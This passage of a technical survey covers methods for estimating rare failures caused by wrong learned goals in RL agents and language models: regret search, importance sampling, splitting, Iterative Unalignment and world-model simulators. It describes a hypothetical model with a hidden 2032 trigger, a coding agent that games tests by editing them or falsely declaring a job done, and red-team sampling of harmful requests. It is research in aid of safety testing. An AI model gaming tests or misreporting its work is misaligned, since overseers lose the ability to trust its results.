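The assumption is plausible for falls, since a pose that is hard for a good balancer will usually be hard for a bad one. It is less clear for goals, which can change abruptly during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to reach cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then switched to heading reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in the last stage. Regret fell sharply at each change.

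For a mouse like this, the earlier versions would be a reasonable guide. A predictor trained on the middle stage would rate cheese away from the top left as dangerous, and if the final mouse still ignored the cheese in a few places, they would probably be among those positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also saw a mouse learn a simpler, wrong goal first, in the maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of training levels, the mouse was still going for the dish after 200 million training steps, but gradually stopped as training continued.

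In Monster Gridworld, by contrast, a predictor trained on a weak agent's failures would probably misdirect the search. The agent's excessive liking for shields shows only after it has destroyed the monsters, and a weak agent seldom gets that far. Its failures would mostly be collisions with monsters, so the predictor would steer the search toward levels where the monsters are hardest to destroy, and away from the situation that exposes the wrong goal. More generally, an agent may need considerable skill before a wrong goal visibly changes its behavior.

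Weaker agents can also help only to a limited extent. A clumsy humanoid's record contains many more falls because it falls more often from ordinary poses. But an agent's disregard for the coin is visible only when the coin is out of place, and the level generator determines how often that happens. If it happens in one level in 100,000, then 200,000 training episodes contain about two such levels, so even a version that always ignored the coin would supply about two useful failures. The same record could easily contain thousands of deaths from monsters and lava, so a predictor trained on "did not get the coin" would learn which levels are dangerous.

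A tester can reduce this problem by saving old versions of the agent and running them on a much more varied set of levels. Testers of language models can likewise learn from less safe variants of a model. The levels still have to include the feature that separates the two goals, and the failure label should exclude runs that went wrong because the agent lacked skill.

### Adversaries that learn to cause failures

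Choosing the start is not enough if the failure depends on what happens during the run. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that controls the chance events at every step. Their test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller keeps upright while random pushes disturb it. The adversary is a network that takes the rod's current angle and speed as input and outputs a distribution for the next push. The method doesn't require access to the controller's internals.

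Training follows the cross-entropy method, except that each round trains the network to make the pushes in the riskiest runs more likely. The network can respond to a lean that has already begun, whereas standard cross-entropy would use the same distribution of pushes whatever the rod was doing. Corso and colleagues derive a policy-gradient version, which learns from whole runs, and a value-based version, which learns to predict the chance of failure after each push.

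The rod fell about once in 40,000 runs when the pushes came in a few fixed sizes, and about once in 51,000 when they could be any size. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which plain sampling would expect about one failure. The table gives the average error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true probability:

| Method | Fixed sizes, one proposal | Fixed sizes, four proposals | Any size, one proposal | Any size, two proposals |
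|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 99% | – | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |

With a single proposal, policy gradient gave estimates that were 51% too low on average. The rod can fall to the left or to the right, and the proposal tended to find only one side. The estimates had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across the ten trials, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. When two proposals were trained together, each specialised in one side and the average error fell to 10%.

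Adding draws from the reference distribution, the safeguard against enormous weights described earlier, didn't improve the results. Corso and colleagues suggest that those draws never included a failure, so they added nothing to the estimate. Their early attempts with many controlled variables per step also failed, which is a serious limitation for controlling a whole game level or a crowd of pedestrians. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), a follow-up from the same university, replaces the hard failure condition with a relaxed one while training the proposal. On four systems that act over time, its estimates were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier importance-sampling methods.

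Another way to avoid missing a side is to make the space easier to search. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) trains a normalizing flow, the kind of network used in neural bridge sampling, on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, such as a robot's final position and heading. The flow maps these outcomes to a latent space, where two groups of failures that were far apart can lie closer together, so a simple proposal distribution can cover both. To guide the search, the method encloses some example failures in the smallest possible ellipsoid and scores each point by its distance from the ellipsoid.

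The table compares the cross-entropy method in the latent space and in the original space. Coverage here is the fraction of real failures that have at least one generated sample nearby:

| System | Failure probability | Error, latent space | Error, original space | Coverage, latent and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.0072 | +48% ± 8% | −54% ± 27% | 0.79 and 0.38 |
| Racing car | 0.0062 | −4% ± 1% | −1% ± 66% | 0.81 and 0.56 |
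| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.0043 | −62% ± 0.1% | −100% ± 0% | 0.59 and 0.02 |

The latent space improves coverage, but better coverage didn't always give a good estimate. With 300,000 draws on the F-16, the method underestimated the failure probability by more than half, with almost no variation between trials. Plain sampling with 300,000 simulator runs would have had a relative error of about 3%. The comparison is a little unfair because a draw from the flow doesn't require a simulator run, but training the flow took a million runs, which already contained about 4,300 failures.

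Neither approach solves the cold-start problem for a wrong goal. The pendulum adversary needs a risk score that rises before failure. Kruse and colleagues' method needs example failures, or a user who can describe where the failures are. In Monster Gridworld, the number of monsters left could guide either an adversary or splitting, but in both cases only if the tester already had some idea of the wrong goal.

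### Searching for high regret

Regret is high wherever a wrong goal leads the agent to a worse result than it could have achieved, so a tester can use it to search for wrong goals without specifying one in advance. The experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are the best evidence that such a search works. The researchers used regret to choose training levels, but their method of finding those levels is also relevant to testing.

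The researchers compared their results with domain randomization, which trains on random levels from a fixed distribution. This is the standard training discussed earlier, with thresholds of about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner maze and 1% in the dish maze. Its threshold in Keys and Chests was also about 10%. The researchers checked that these agents were competent. The agents did well on ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner, collected the dish or hoarded keys.

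They compared this with two regret-seeking adversaries, algorithms that continually pick levels where the agent's regret is high. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores 4,096 levels for training. It draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, each copy had 12 small edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. The edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so they could make more distinguishing levels only from existing ones, not from ordinary levels.

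Both adversaries picked distinguishing levels much more often than they occur in the training distribution, except in one set of Keys and Chests runs. When 1% of levels in the corner maze were distinguishing, every regret-based method trained a mouse that went for the cheese. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The settings for the two cheese mazes imply that ACCEL drew about 1.6 million new levels per training run. At the lowest share, only about 16 of those would have been distinguishing, but ACCEL found, kept and copied them. In the dish maze, at the lowest shares, domain randomization achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

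When no training level was distinguishing, PLR and this version of ACCEL had nothing to amplify. The researchers then let the last edit put the cheese anywhere in the maze or change whether keys or chests were scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels even then. This is encouraging, but the new edits made the search easy, because moving the cheese at random nearly always produces a distinguishing level. In an environment with hundreds of features, most random edits would change something irrelevant to the goal.

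They also prove that training against the worst case would prevent goal misgeneralization if it worked perfectly. If an agent's average regret is at most ε under every mix of levels, it is at most ε under the deployment mix, so the agent's average return there is within ε of the best possible. The practical methods didn't reach this ideal. The researchers tested individual mice on 122 levels that were identical except for the position of the cheese, and some mice did badly at certain positions even though they usually found the cheese elsewhere. An agent trained this way may therefore have a small, scattered failure region. A tester can check all 122 positions in a maze, but would need a rare-event method to find the failures in a larger environment.

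Low return is a simpler target than high regret, but it steers the search towards levels where no agent can score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the adversaries to minimise return in the corner maze, walls made the cheese unreachable in about 80% of the levels in the store, compared with about 18% of newly generated corner levels. Low return in these levels is not evidence about the agent's goal. Regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, so these levels have zero regret and a search for high regret excludes them.

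### Estimating the best achievable return

The researchers calculated exact regret in Keys and Chests by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level. Realistic tasks seldom allow this, so they also tested a general estimate of regret, which subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had got there during training.

This estimate badly misled the search in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels contain only 3 chests, so an agent that is still learning rarely gets a high return in them by luck. Its best recorded return is then too low, which makes its estimated regret too low as well. ACCEL stopped favouring distinguishing levels and trained a worse agent than domain randomization did. It even did worse than PLR, probably because editing levels let it optimise the faulty estimate further. *Improving Regret Approximation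 for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem is worse in larger environments. It proposes a different approximation that identified such levels better in its experiments.

A tester with a finished agent faces a worse version of this problem. An agent in training changes and explores, so it may eventually reach the cheese and show that a better return was possible. A finished mouse that always walks to the corner gets the same return every time. Its best recorded return equals its average, so its estimated regret is exactly zero even in levels where it ignores the cheese.

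The tester therefore needs a separate estimate of the return that was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a second agent, an approach used in earlier work on regret-based training. But a second mouse trained on the same levels could also learn to go to the corner, and comparing the two would then show no regret. The second mouse would have to train on the levels under test until it did well by the true goal. Doing this for every candidate level would take a lot of compute, but a tester could first narrow down the candidates with a score that is quick to compute. A human demonstration or a hand-written solution would also work, since one good run in a level proves that a better return was possible.

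### From high-regret levels to a probability

A regret search finds situations but doesn't estimate their probabilities. Even if 90% of the levels in ACCEL's store are distinguishing, the agent may rarely meet such levels. Like subset simulation, ACCEL keeps the most promising samples and changes them slightly. But it leaves out the acceptance rule that keeps the copies distributed like ordinary situations, so the tester can't tell from the store how likely a level was to begin with.

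Importance weights could restore the probabilities, but they require the probability of each chosen level under both the reference distribution and the search. He and colleagues can calculate these because their method picks from a fixed list of candidates with recorded probabilities. It also mixes in some uniform sampling so that every candidate has a chance of being picked. They point out that reweighting can't recover a situation the search never selected. But a level's probability under the search is practically impossible to calculate after thousands of rounds of ranking, copying and editing.

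It is more practical to use the search only to find which features of a level lead to failure, then sample again from a simple proposal distribution. Suppose the search finds many levels in which the agent runs past a misplaced coin. As in the earlier example, the coin is misplaced in one level in 100,000, and the agent misses it in 40% of those. The tester can change the level generator so that the coin is misplaced half the time. Each level with a misplaced coin then has an importance weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 20% of all runs are failures. Estimating the failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ to within 10% then takes about 400 runs, compared with 25 million for plain sampling.

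The calculation is this simple only because the generator has a single setting for the relevant feature. It also assumes that the modified generator positions misplaced coins the same way the original does. If the tester put them only where the search had found failures, the estimate would omit failures everywhere else.

If the original generator never puts the coin out of place, every level the search found has a weight of zero. The tester then needs a forecast of how often the coin will be out of place after deployment, which the search can't provide.

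## Estimating rare behaviour in language models

A language model's failures can be rare because few prompts trigger them or because few of the replies it samples at random for a given prompt are bad. Each current method handles only one of these cases. Some search over prompts and assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, while others keep the prompt fixed and search over replies.

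A wrong goal would mostly cause failures on rare prompts. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling a million replies to a prompt set in 2026 would not reveal the problem. However, methods that search over replies are more developed than methods that search over prompts, and researchers have tried them on larger models and more realistic failures.

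### Rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a simple version of the prompt problem. A small transformer with one, two or four layers reads a string of random tokens and outputs the token it scores highest. A "failure" is an output that matches a chosen target token. The targets are harmless, but the researchers could measure how often each one comes up by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then tested how well methods using far less computation could estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

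Two of the methods use importance sampling but search differently for inputs that produce the target. The simpler one chooses the token at each position independently, using the model's gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score. The other changes the input step by step with a Markov chain, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the target's probability even when no tested input produces it. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the output. One such method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that favours the target and a remainder, then pairs the first part from one input with the remainder from another. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million pairs, some of which may produce the target even if none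 of the inputs did.

The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent. Suppose the target appears only when the first part is unusually large and the remainder is unusually favourable, and each condition holds for one in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target appears with probability 10⁻⁸. But if the inputs that make the first part large always make the remainder unfavourable, the true probability is zero and the method still gives about 10⁻⁸. The method first rescales the activations to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

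Importance sampling performed best in these experiments, but Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising. The 2032 example suggests why. A search over prompts may never find one containing convincing evidence that the year is 2032, but whatever mechanism checks for that evidence is already in the network.

The scoring also helped importance sampling. For the rarest targets, its search often finds no input that produces the target, so it returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. A tester with a new model doesn't have those probabilities, so they couldn't make this adjustment and would be left with an estimate of zero.

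Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations instead, in a method called GA-AMLS. Splitting needs copies that can move a little at a time, which is difficult with text because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Activations vary continuously, so small steps are possible. The importance function is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it rises above zero exactly when the target becomes the output. Each copy takes small random steps that drift toward typical activations, and the method rejects any step that takes the importance function below the current level.

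The method needs a formula for the distribution of ordinary activations so that it can keep the copies distributed the same way. No such formula exists, so Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, to each rescaled component. The result is the target's probability under the fitted distribution, and it can be very sensitive to that distribution's tails. For example, a value at least six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in a billion under a normal distribution, but about one in 3,500 under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. When Parulekar and Liu fitted normal distributions instead, the error during tuning was typically about five times as large.

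Across 256 target tokens, GA-AMLS had a lower average error than quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes, measured on a logarithmic scale that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Quadratic logit decomposition's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS's errors varied more from token to token. The ranking reverses if underestimates count much more heavily than overestimates.

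The researchers traced some of the worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones. Fitting each component separately also brings back the assumption that the components are independent, although a tester can see this assumption and replace it. The reference values are uncertain too, because a target with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

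A more serious drawback for studying learned goals is that the activations found by the search may not correspond to any text. The tester could then have a failure probability but no prompt that demonstrates the failure. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model would probably learn more from one clear example. The experiments also differ greatly from real use, because the inputs are strings of independent random tokens and the event is a single output token.

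### Rare replies to the same prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

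These counts depend heavily on the judge, another language model that scores the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is better than this, because even if all the Olmo flags were mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the false-positive rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. For mistakes to explain the Llama result too, the judge would have to make them about seven times as often on Llama's replies. Most of the difference is therefore probably real, although some of the rarest "failures" may be the judge's mistakes.

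Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling, with a less safe variant of the model as the proposal distribution. To keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven, they bring the proposal closer to the original model by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token and switching to the original model after the first few tokens.

Switching back to the original model after a few tokens can matter more than mixing it into each token's distribution. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, the ratio for one token can't exceed 2, but the weight of a 100-token reply can still be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the original model also takes over after five tokens, the remaining ratios all equal 1 and the weight can't exceed 32. This works well when the opening words largely decide whether the model complies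 or refuses. It would help less with a failure that develops gradually over a long reply.

The researchers choose the strength of the variant, the mixing share and the switching point with an adaptation of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then use the same settings for all of them. Their estimates match those from 10,000 plain samples but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴, while 500 plain samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure.

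This comparison is less convincing for the rarest failures. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples have a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the plain estimate was zero, and they acknowledge that the other small estimates are noisy. Some of their importance-sampling estimates are far too small to check realistically with plain sampling, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

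They also used harmless but leading questions to test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and hallucination, in which it makes things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The most important result for goals is that an ordinary change of wording could shift the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original request to 1.4 × 10⁻³ for a close paraphrase. If the other paraphrases never led to a failure, the average over all 26 wordings would be about 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 400 times the estimate for the original. A tester would therefore learn little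 about the risk in use from even a perfect estimate for a single prompt. As with agents and levels, a tester with a limited budget should usually try more prompts rather than sample one prompt more thoroughly.

Estimates for many prompts can support a forecast of the worst one. If a share s of prompts has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

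1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both groups. It doesn't show how well the forecast would work if users began asking for different things.

### Steering without observed failures

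Angell and colleagues' approach needs examples of the behaviour to build the less safe variant, and observed failures to tune it. A tester may have neither for a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a surrogate for guidance, which is a score the tester can calculate even for outputs that don't fail.

The proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. In each round of training, the copy produces a batch of outputs, and the method adjusts the copy to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for departing from the original model. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the log-probability that the copy gives to that word, averaged over positions, which is useful even if the word never appears.

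To reduce the two parts of the variance described earlier, the surrogate makes failures more common and the penalty keeps their weights from becoming too uneven. Balancing the two is difficult because the copy concentrates on a few ways of producing the word if the penalty is too weak, and failures stay rare if it is too strong. The method strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are more even than necessary.

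Yang and colleagues also tried a penalty based more directly on the unevenness of the weights, but it worked less well. The outputs that contribute most to the unevenness are ones the copy rarely produces, so a batch usually misses them. The penalty they chose compares the copy's and the original's probabilities for every possible next token, at each position in outputs the copy produces.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or piece of a word in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The probability of these events can also be measured another way, which makes it possible to check the method's estimates. At each position, the model calculates the probability that the target comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the target first appears gives a number whose average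 over ordinary outputs is exactly the probability of the event. With about a million outputs, the researchers could measure a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 1%. There is no such shortcut for an event like "the agent deleted important data", so nobody can yet check the method's accuracy on comparably rare failures of that kind.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 Small with 10-token outputs. It gives the number of outputs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column divides the total computation for plain sampling by the total for Iterative Unalignment, including the training of the copy:

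| Event | Probability | Outputs, plain sampling | Outputs, Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three common tokens in any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007× |

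For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving in computing time on GPT-2 Small was more than 800-fold at every output length and level of accuracy shown. For 50-token outputs, computing took about 37 minutes instead of 25 days. In the last row of the table, failures are so common that training the copy takes far more computing time than it saves.

The events with several tokens are more relevant to real failures, which usually require more than one step. The savings are smaller for these events, partly because they are more common, so plain sampling needs fewer outputs, and partly because they are harder to steer toward. The rarest event with three tokens in any order needed nearly 12 times as many outputs as the single tokens, although it is far more probable. Three tokens can come in six orders, and the copy has to produce all six often enough. Gemma-2 needed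 about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 Small for single tokens of similar rarity.

Two methods that resemble splitting did badly on similar events. In the first, Yang and colleagues repeatedly copied the partial outputs that seemed most likely to lead to the target, judging each by looking two tokens ahead. Over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, this was slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because repeated copying left only a few distinct openings.

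The second method, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), uses a Markov chain that cuts an output at a random point, rewrites the rest, and favours outputs with higher scores. Yang and colleagues gave it more computation than a small Iterative Unalignment estimate, even counting the latter's training. It estimated a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ as 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, but never produced any of the three events with probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶. Yang and colleagues warn that such chains can pass a standard convergence check and still miss the event. They used the same settings for every event, so a version tuned to each event might do better.

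All of this depends on a suitable surrogate. Yang and colleagues describe surrogates by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of the event that the surrogate scores highly, and precision is the share of high-scoring outputs that belong to the event. High recall is essential, but high precision is not, because a surrogate that scores too many outputs highly only wastes runs. The penalty can't make up for low recall, because it limits how far the copy moves toward the surrogate but contains no information about the failures the surrogate misses.

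In a small test, the researchers used a copy trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate several other events. Its estimates were most accurate for the event it was trained on. They were less accurate when other words also counted, so that the surrogate missed part of the event, and when the event required further words, so that the surrogate was too broad.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

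Importance weights tend to become more uneven as outputs get longer. Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from May 2026, avoids them. It requires a less safe variant of the model in which the failure is common. At each step, the tester blends the two models' scores for every possible next token, with weight α on the original model and 1 − α on the variant, and samples from the blend. The tester then measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common enough to count. Once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in a roughly straight line as α increases, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate.

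For example, if the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. With 100 runs at each point, one more failure at α = 0.7 would raise the measured rate there to 2% and the estimate to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Fitting the line to more points reduces this sensitivity, but the true failure rate may not follow the line beyond the last measurement.

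The developers tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They divided these requests into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 replies and those it never complied with. The method separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and it matched plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many runs.

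This test measures only ranking, so a method would get the same score if all its estimates were ten times too low. The comparison with importance sampling was also somewhat unfair, because the developers sampled directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had improved their proposal distribution by mixing and switching between the models.

In an online discussion of the method, one reader objected that the less safe variant may fail differently from the original. Suppose the failure is insulting the user. The variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", while the original says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. As the blend moves toward the variant, "numbskull" becomes more common and "buffoon" doesn't. Extrapolating the line back to the original therefore gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true rate of insults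 is 11 times higher.

Importance sampling also has trouble with this example. If the variant says "numbskull" half the time and "buffoon" once in ten million replies, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no "buffoon", and the estimate will again be about one in a million. Enough samples would correct the importance sampling estimate, but the extrapolation would stay wrong however many runs the tester did.

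The reader proposed limiting how much more likely any token can become than under the original model. With a total limit of 1,000 times, "numbskull" could rise to at most 0.1% and "buffoon" to 1%. A variant trained to produce insults within that limit would do better by choosing "buffoon", the original model's more common failure. The limit also guarantees a lower bound on the original model's failure rate. If the limited variant fails in 1% of runs, the original must fail in at least 1 in 100,000. The limit gives no upper bound, because the variant may still miss some kinds of failure.

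The developers liked the idea but replied that it belonged with importance sampling, since it is a way to choose the sampling distribution. The reader agreed but suspected that it would also improve the extrapolation if the trend stayed linear. This reply came before the insult example and doesn't resolve it. The extrapolation is reliable only if the less safe variant and the original fail in similar ways.

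This condition is especially doubtful for wrong goals. A variant that complies with more harmful requests won't necessarily pursue the same wrong goal more often. The tester would need a variant that does, and would find it hard to recognise one without already knowing the goal. Earlier versions of the model might work, but they may have had different goals, as with the mouse whose behaviour changed abruptly during training.

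### What a wrong goal would require

These experiments estimate how often models produce certain tokens, profanity, compliance with harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination. None of them tests for a wrong goal. Sycophancy is the closest, because a model trained on human approval could learn to please people instead of helping them. But a model that gives in to a leading question only once in a thousand replies is probably making a mistake rather than pursuing a goal to please people.

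Methods that search over replies are of limited use for detecting a wrong goal, because the difficult part is finding a prompt that reveals it. Researchers have so far applied methods for finding rare prompts only to random tokens and tiny models.

Long agentic runs are different because, as in Monster Gridworld, the agent's own choices affect which situations it reaches. It therefore makes sense to search over outputs. Iterative Unalignment is the most natural candidate because it doesn't need observed failures, though it does need a surrogate.

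Suppose a coding agent is meant to repair a program but has learned to make the program's tests pass. A failure is a run in which a capable agent makes the tests pass, leaves the program broken and declares the job done. An obvious surrogate for failure is the probability that the agent edits the test file. This surrogate has high precision, but its recall is low because the agent could also fail by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by switching off the part of the program that causes the error.

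A better surrogate would measure something that every such failure must include. For example, the tester could use a hidden check to find the points in a run where the visible tests pass but the program is broken. The surrogate would then be how likely the agent is to declare the job done at those points. This would also pick up honest mistakes, but the final definition of the event can exclude them.

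The narrow surrogate can easily look better. Suppose one run in a million is a failure. Edits to the test file occur in one run in 100,000, and these runs include 30% of the failures. Declaring the job done while the program is broken occurs in one run in 1,000, and these runs include all the failures. If the tester could sample only from the runs each surrogate favours, in their usual proportions, the results would be:

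| Surrogate | Failures among sampled runs | Runs for a 10% error | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the test file | 3% | about 3,200 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Declares the job done while the program is broken | 0.1% | about 100,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

The first surrogate finds failures 30 times as often and gives a consistent estimate, but one that is 70% too low. The second needs many more runs, though still only a thousandth as many as plain sampling.

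The broad surrogate gives no guidance until the agent reaches a point where the tests pass and the program is still broken, and such points may be rare. The ordered-token experiments suggest a remedy. Their surrogate rewards the next token in the sequence until it appears, then the one after it. The tester could first reward progress toward passing the tests without a real repair, and then reward declaring the job done. The first stage is harder to define, because it depends on what happens when the code runs and not just on the agent's token probabilities. It also brings back the problem of recall, because the tester has to think of every way to pass the tests without repairing the program.

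Length is another obstacle. Yang and colleagues' longest outputs have 50 tokens, while an agentic run can have tens of thousands. Small changes at every step of a long run make the weights very uneven, so a tester would probably have to steer only a few important decisions and leave the rest to the original model, much as Angell and colleagues switch back to it after the opening tokens. All these methods except the plain blending of scores also need a good deal of access to the model. Even blending needs the model's score for every possible token, which many commercial services don't provide.

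Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations in which a simulated user answers the model. If the tester leaves the simulated user unchanged, the user's probabilities cancel out of the importance weight. The same is true of files, tools and websites that respond to an agent. The tester doesn't need to know how likely each response was, but does need a way to produce realistic responses over many thousands of runs.

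## Running the search in simulators and learned world models

Rare-event methods run an agent thousands of times in an environment that responds to its actions. Testers can run a CoinRun agent in the same game it is meant to play, but they usually have to test a household robot or a coding agent in a simulation. Differences between the simulation and reality cause errors in the estimate that better sampling doesn't reduce.

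### What each kind of simulator supplies

In a hand-built simulator, programmers write the rules for what happens next and the code that generates starting positions and random disturbances. The tester therefore usually knows the probability density of each random input, which is needed to compute importance weights. The tester can also reset the simulator, and save the full state of a promising run and restart from that state several times, as splitting requires.

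Steered searches in such simulators now work on commercial products as well as research models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two steered searches found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain sampling found none.

However, building a simulator for a general-purpose robot takes a lot of work. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that someone has to create every object, that soft objects are hard to simulate accurately, and that making the images match real camera views can take months.

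A generative world model learns from recordings instead. For a robot, it is usually a video generator that takes the current camera image and the robot's next movements and produces the images that should follow. The robot's policy sees those images and chooses its next movements, and the loop repeats. The two kinds of simulator compare as follows:

| What the tester needs | Hand-built simulator | Generative world model |
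|---|---|---|
| Known density of random inputs | Usually | Only for the model's own noise |
| Resets to a chosen start | Yes | Yes, from an image or a saved history |
| Copies of an unfinished run | Usually | Yes, by saving the history and drawing new noise |
| A program that checks for failure | Usually, from stored positions | No, a person or another model has to judge the video |

Splitting works well in world models because copies of a run separate as soon as the model draws new noise. The first row of the table lists the more serious difficulty.

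### Which probability the weights refer to

Many video models start from random numbers z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and turn them into images. A tester can steer the model by drawing z from a proposal distribution g and weighting each run by φ(z)/g(z), where φ is the standard normal density. Kruse and colleagues used this kind of latent-space sampling to test simulated vehicles. If the proposal covers all the failures, the weighted estimate is unbiased for the failure probability in the model's world, which may differ from the probability in the real world.

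To estimate the real failure probability, each run x would need the weight

p_real(x)/p_proposal(x) = [p_real(x)/p_model(x)] × [p_model(x)/p_proposal(x)].

The tester can calculate the second factor from the noise, but nobody knows the first, which is the ratio of the run's probability in reality to its probability in the model.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model that produces a situation together with a record of how the system behaves in it, and tilts both toward failure. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 runs and leads to failure once in 10,000 times, the failure probability is 10⁻⁷. Tilting only the choice of situation can't raise the failure rate above one in 10,000, but tilting the behavior as well can. The resulting importance weights are exact for the learned distribution. Khandait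 and colleagues argue that this distribution need not match the real system, because separate runs of the system itself supply the information about failures. That is reasonable for finding failures, but a tester who wants to estimate their probability does need the model to match the real system.

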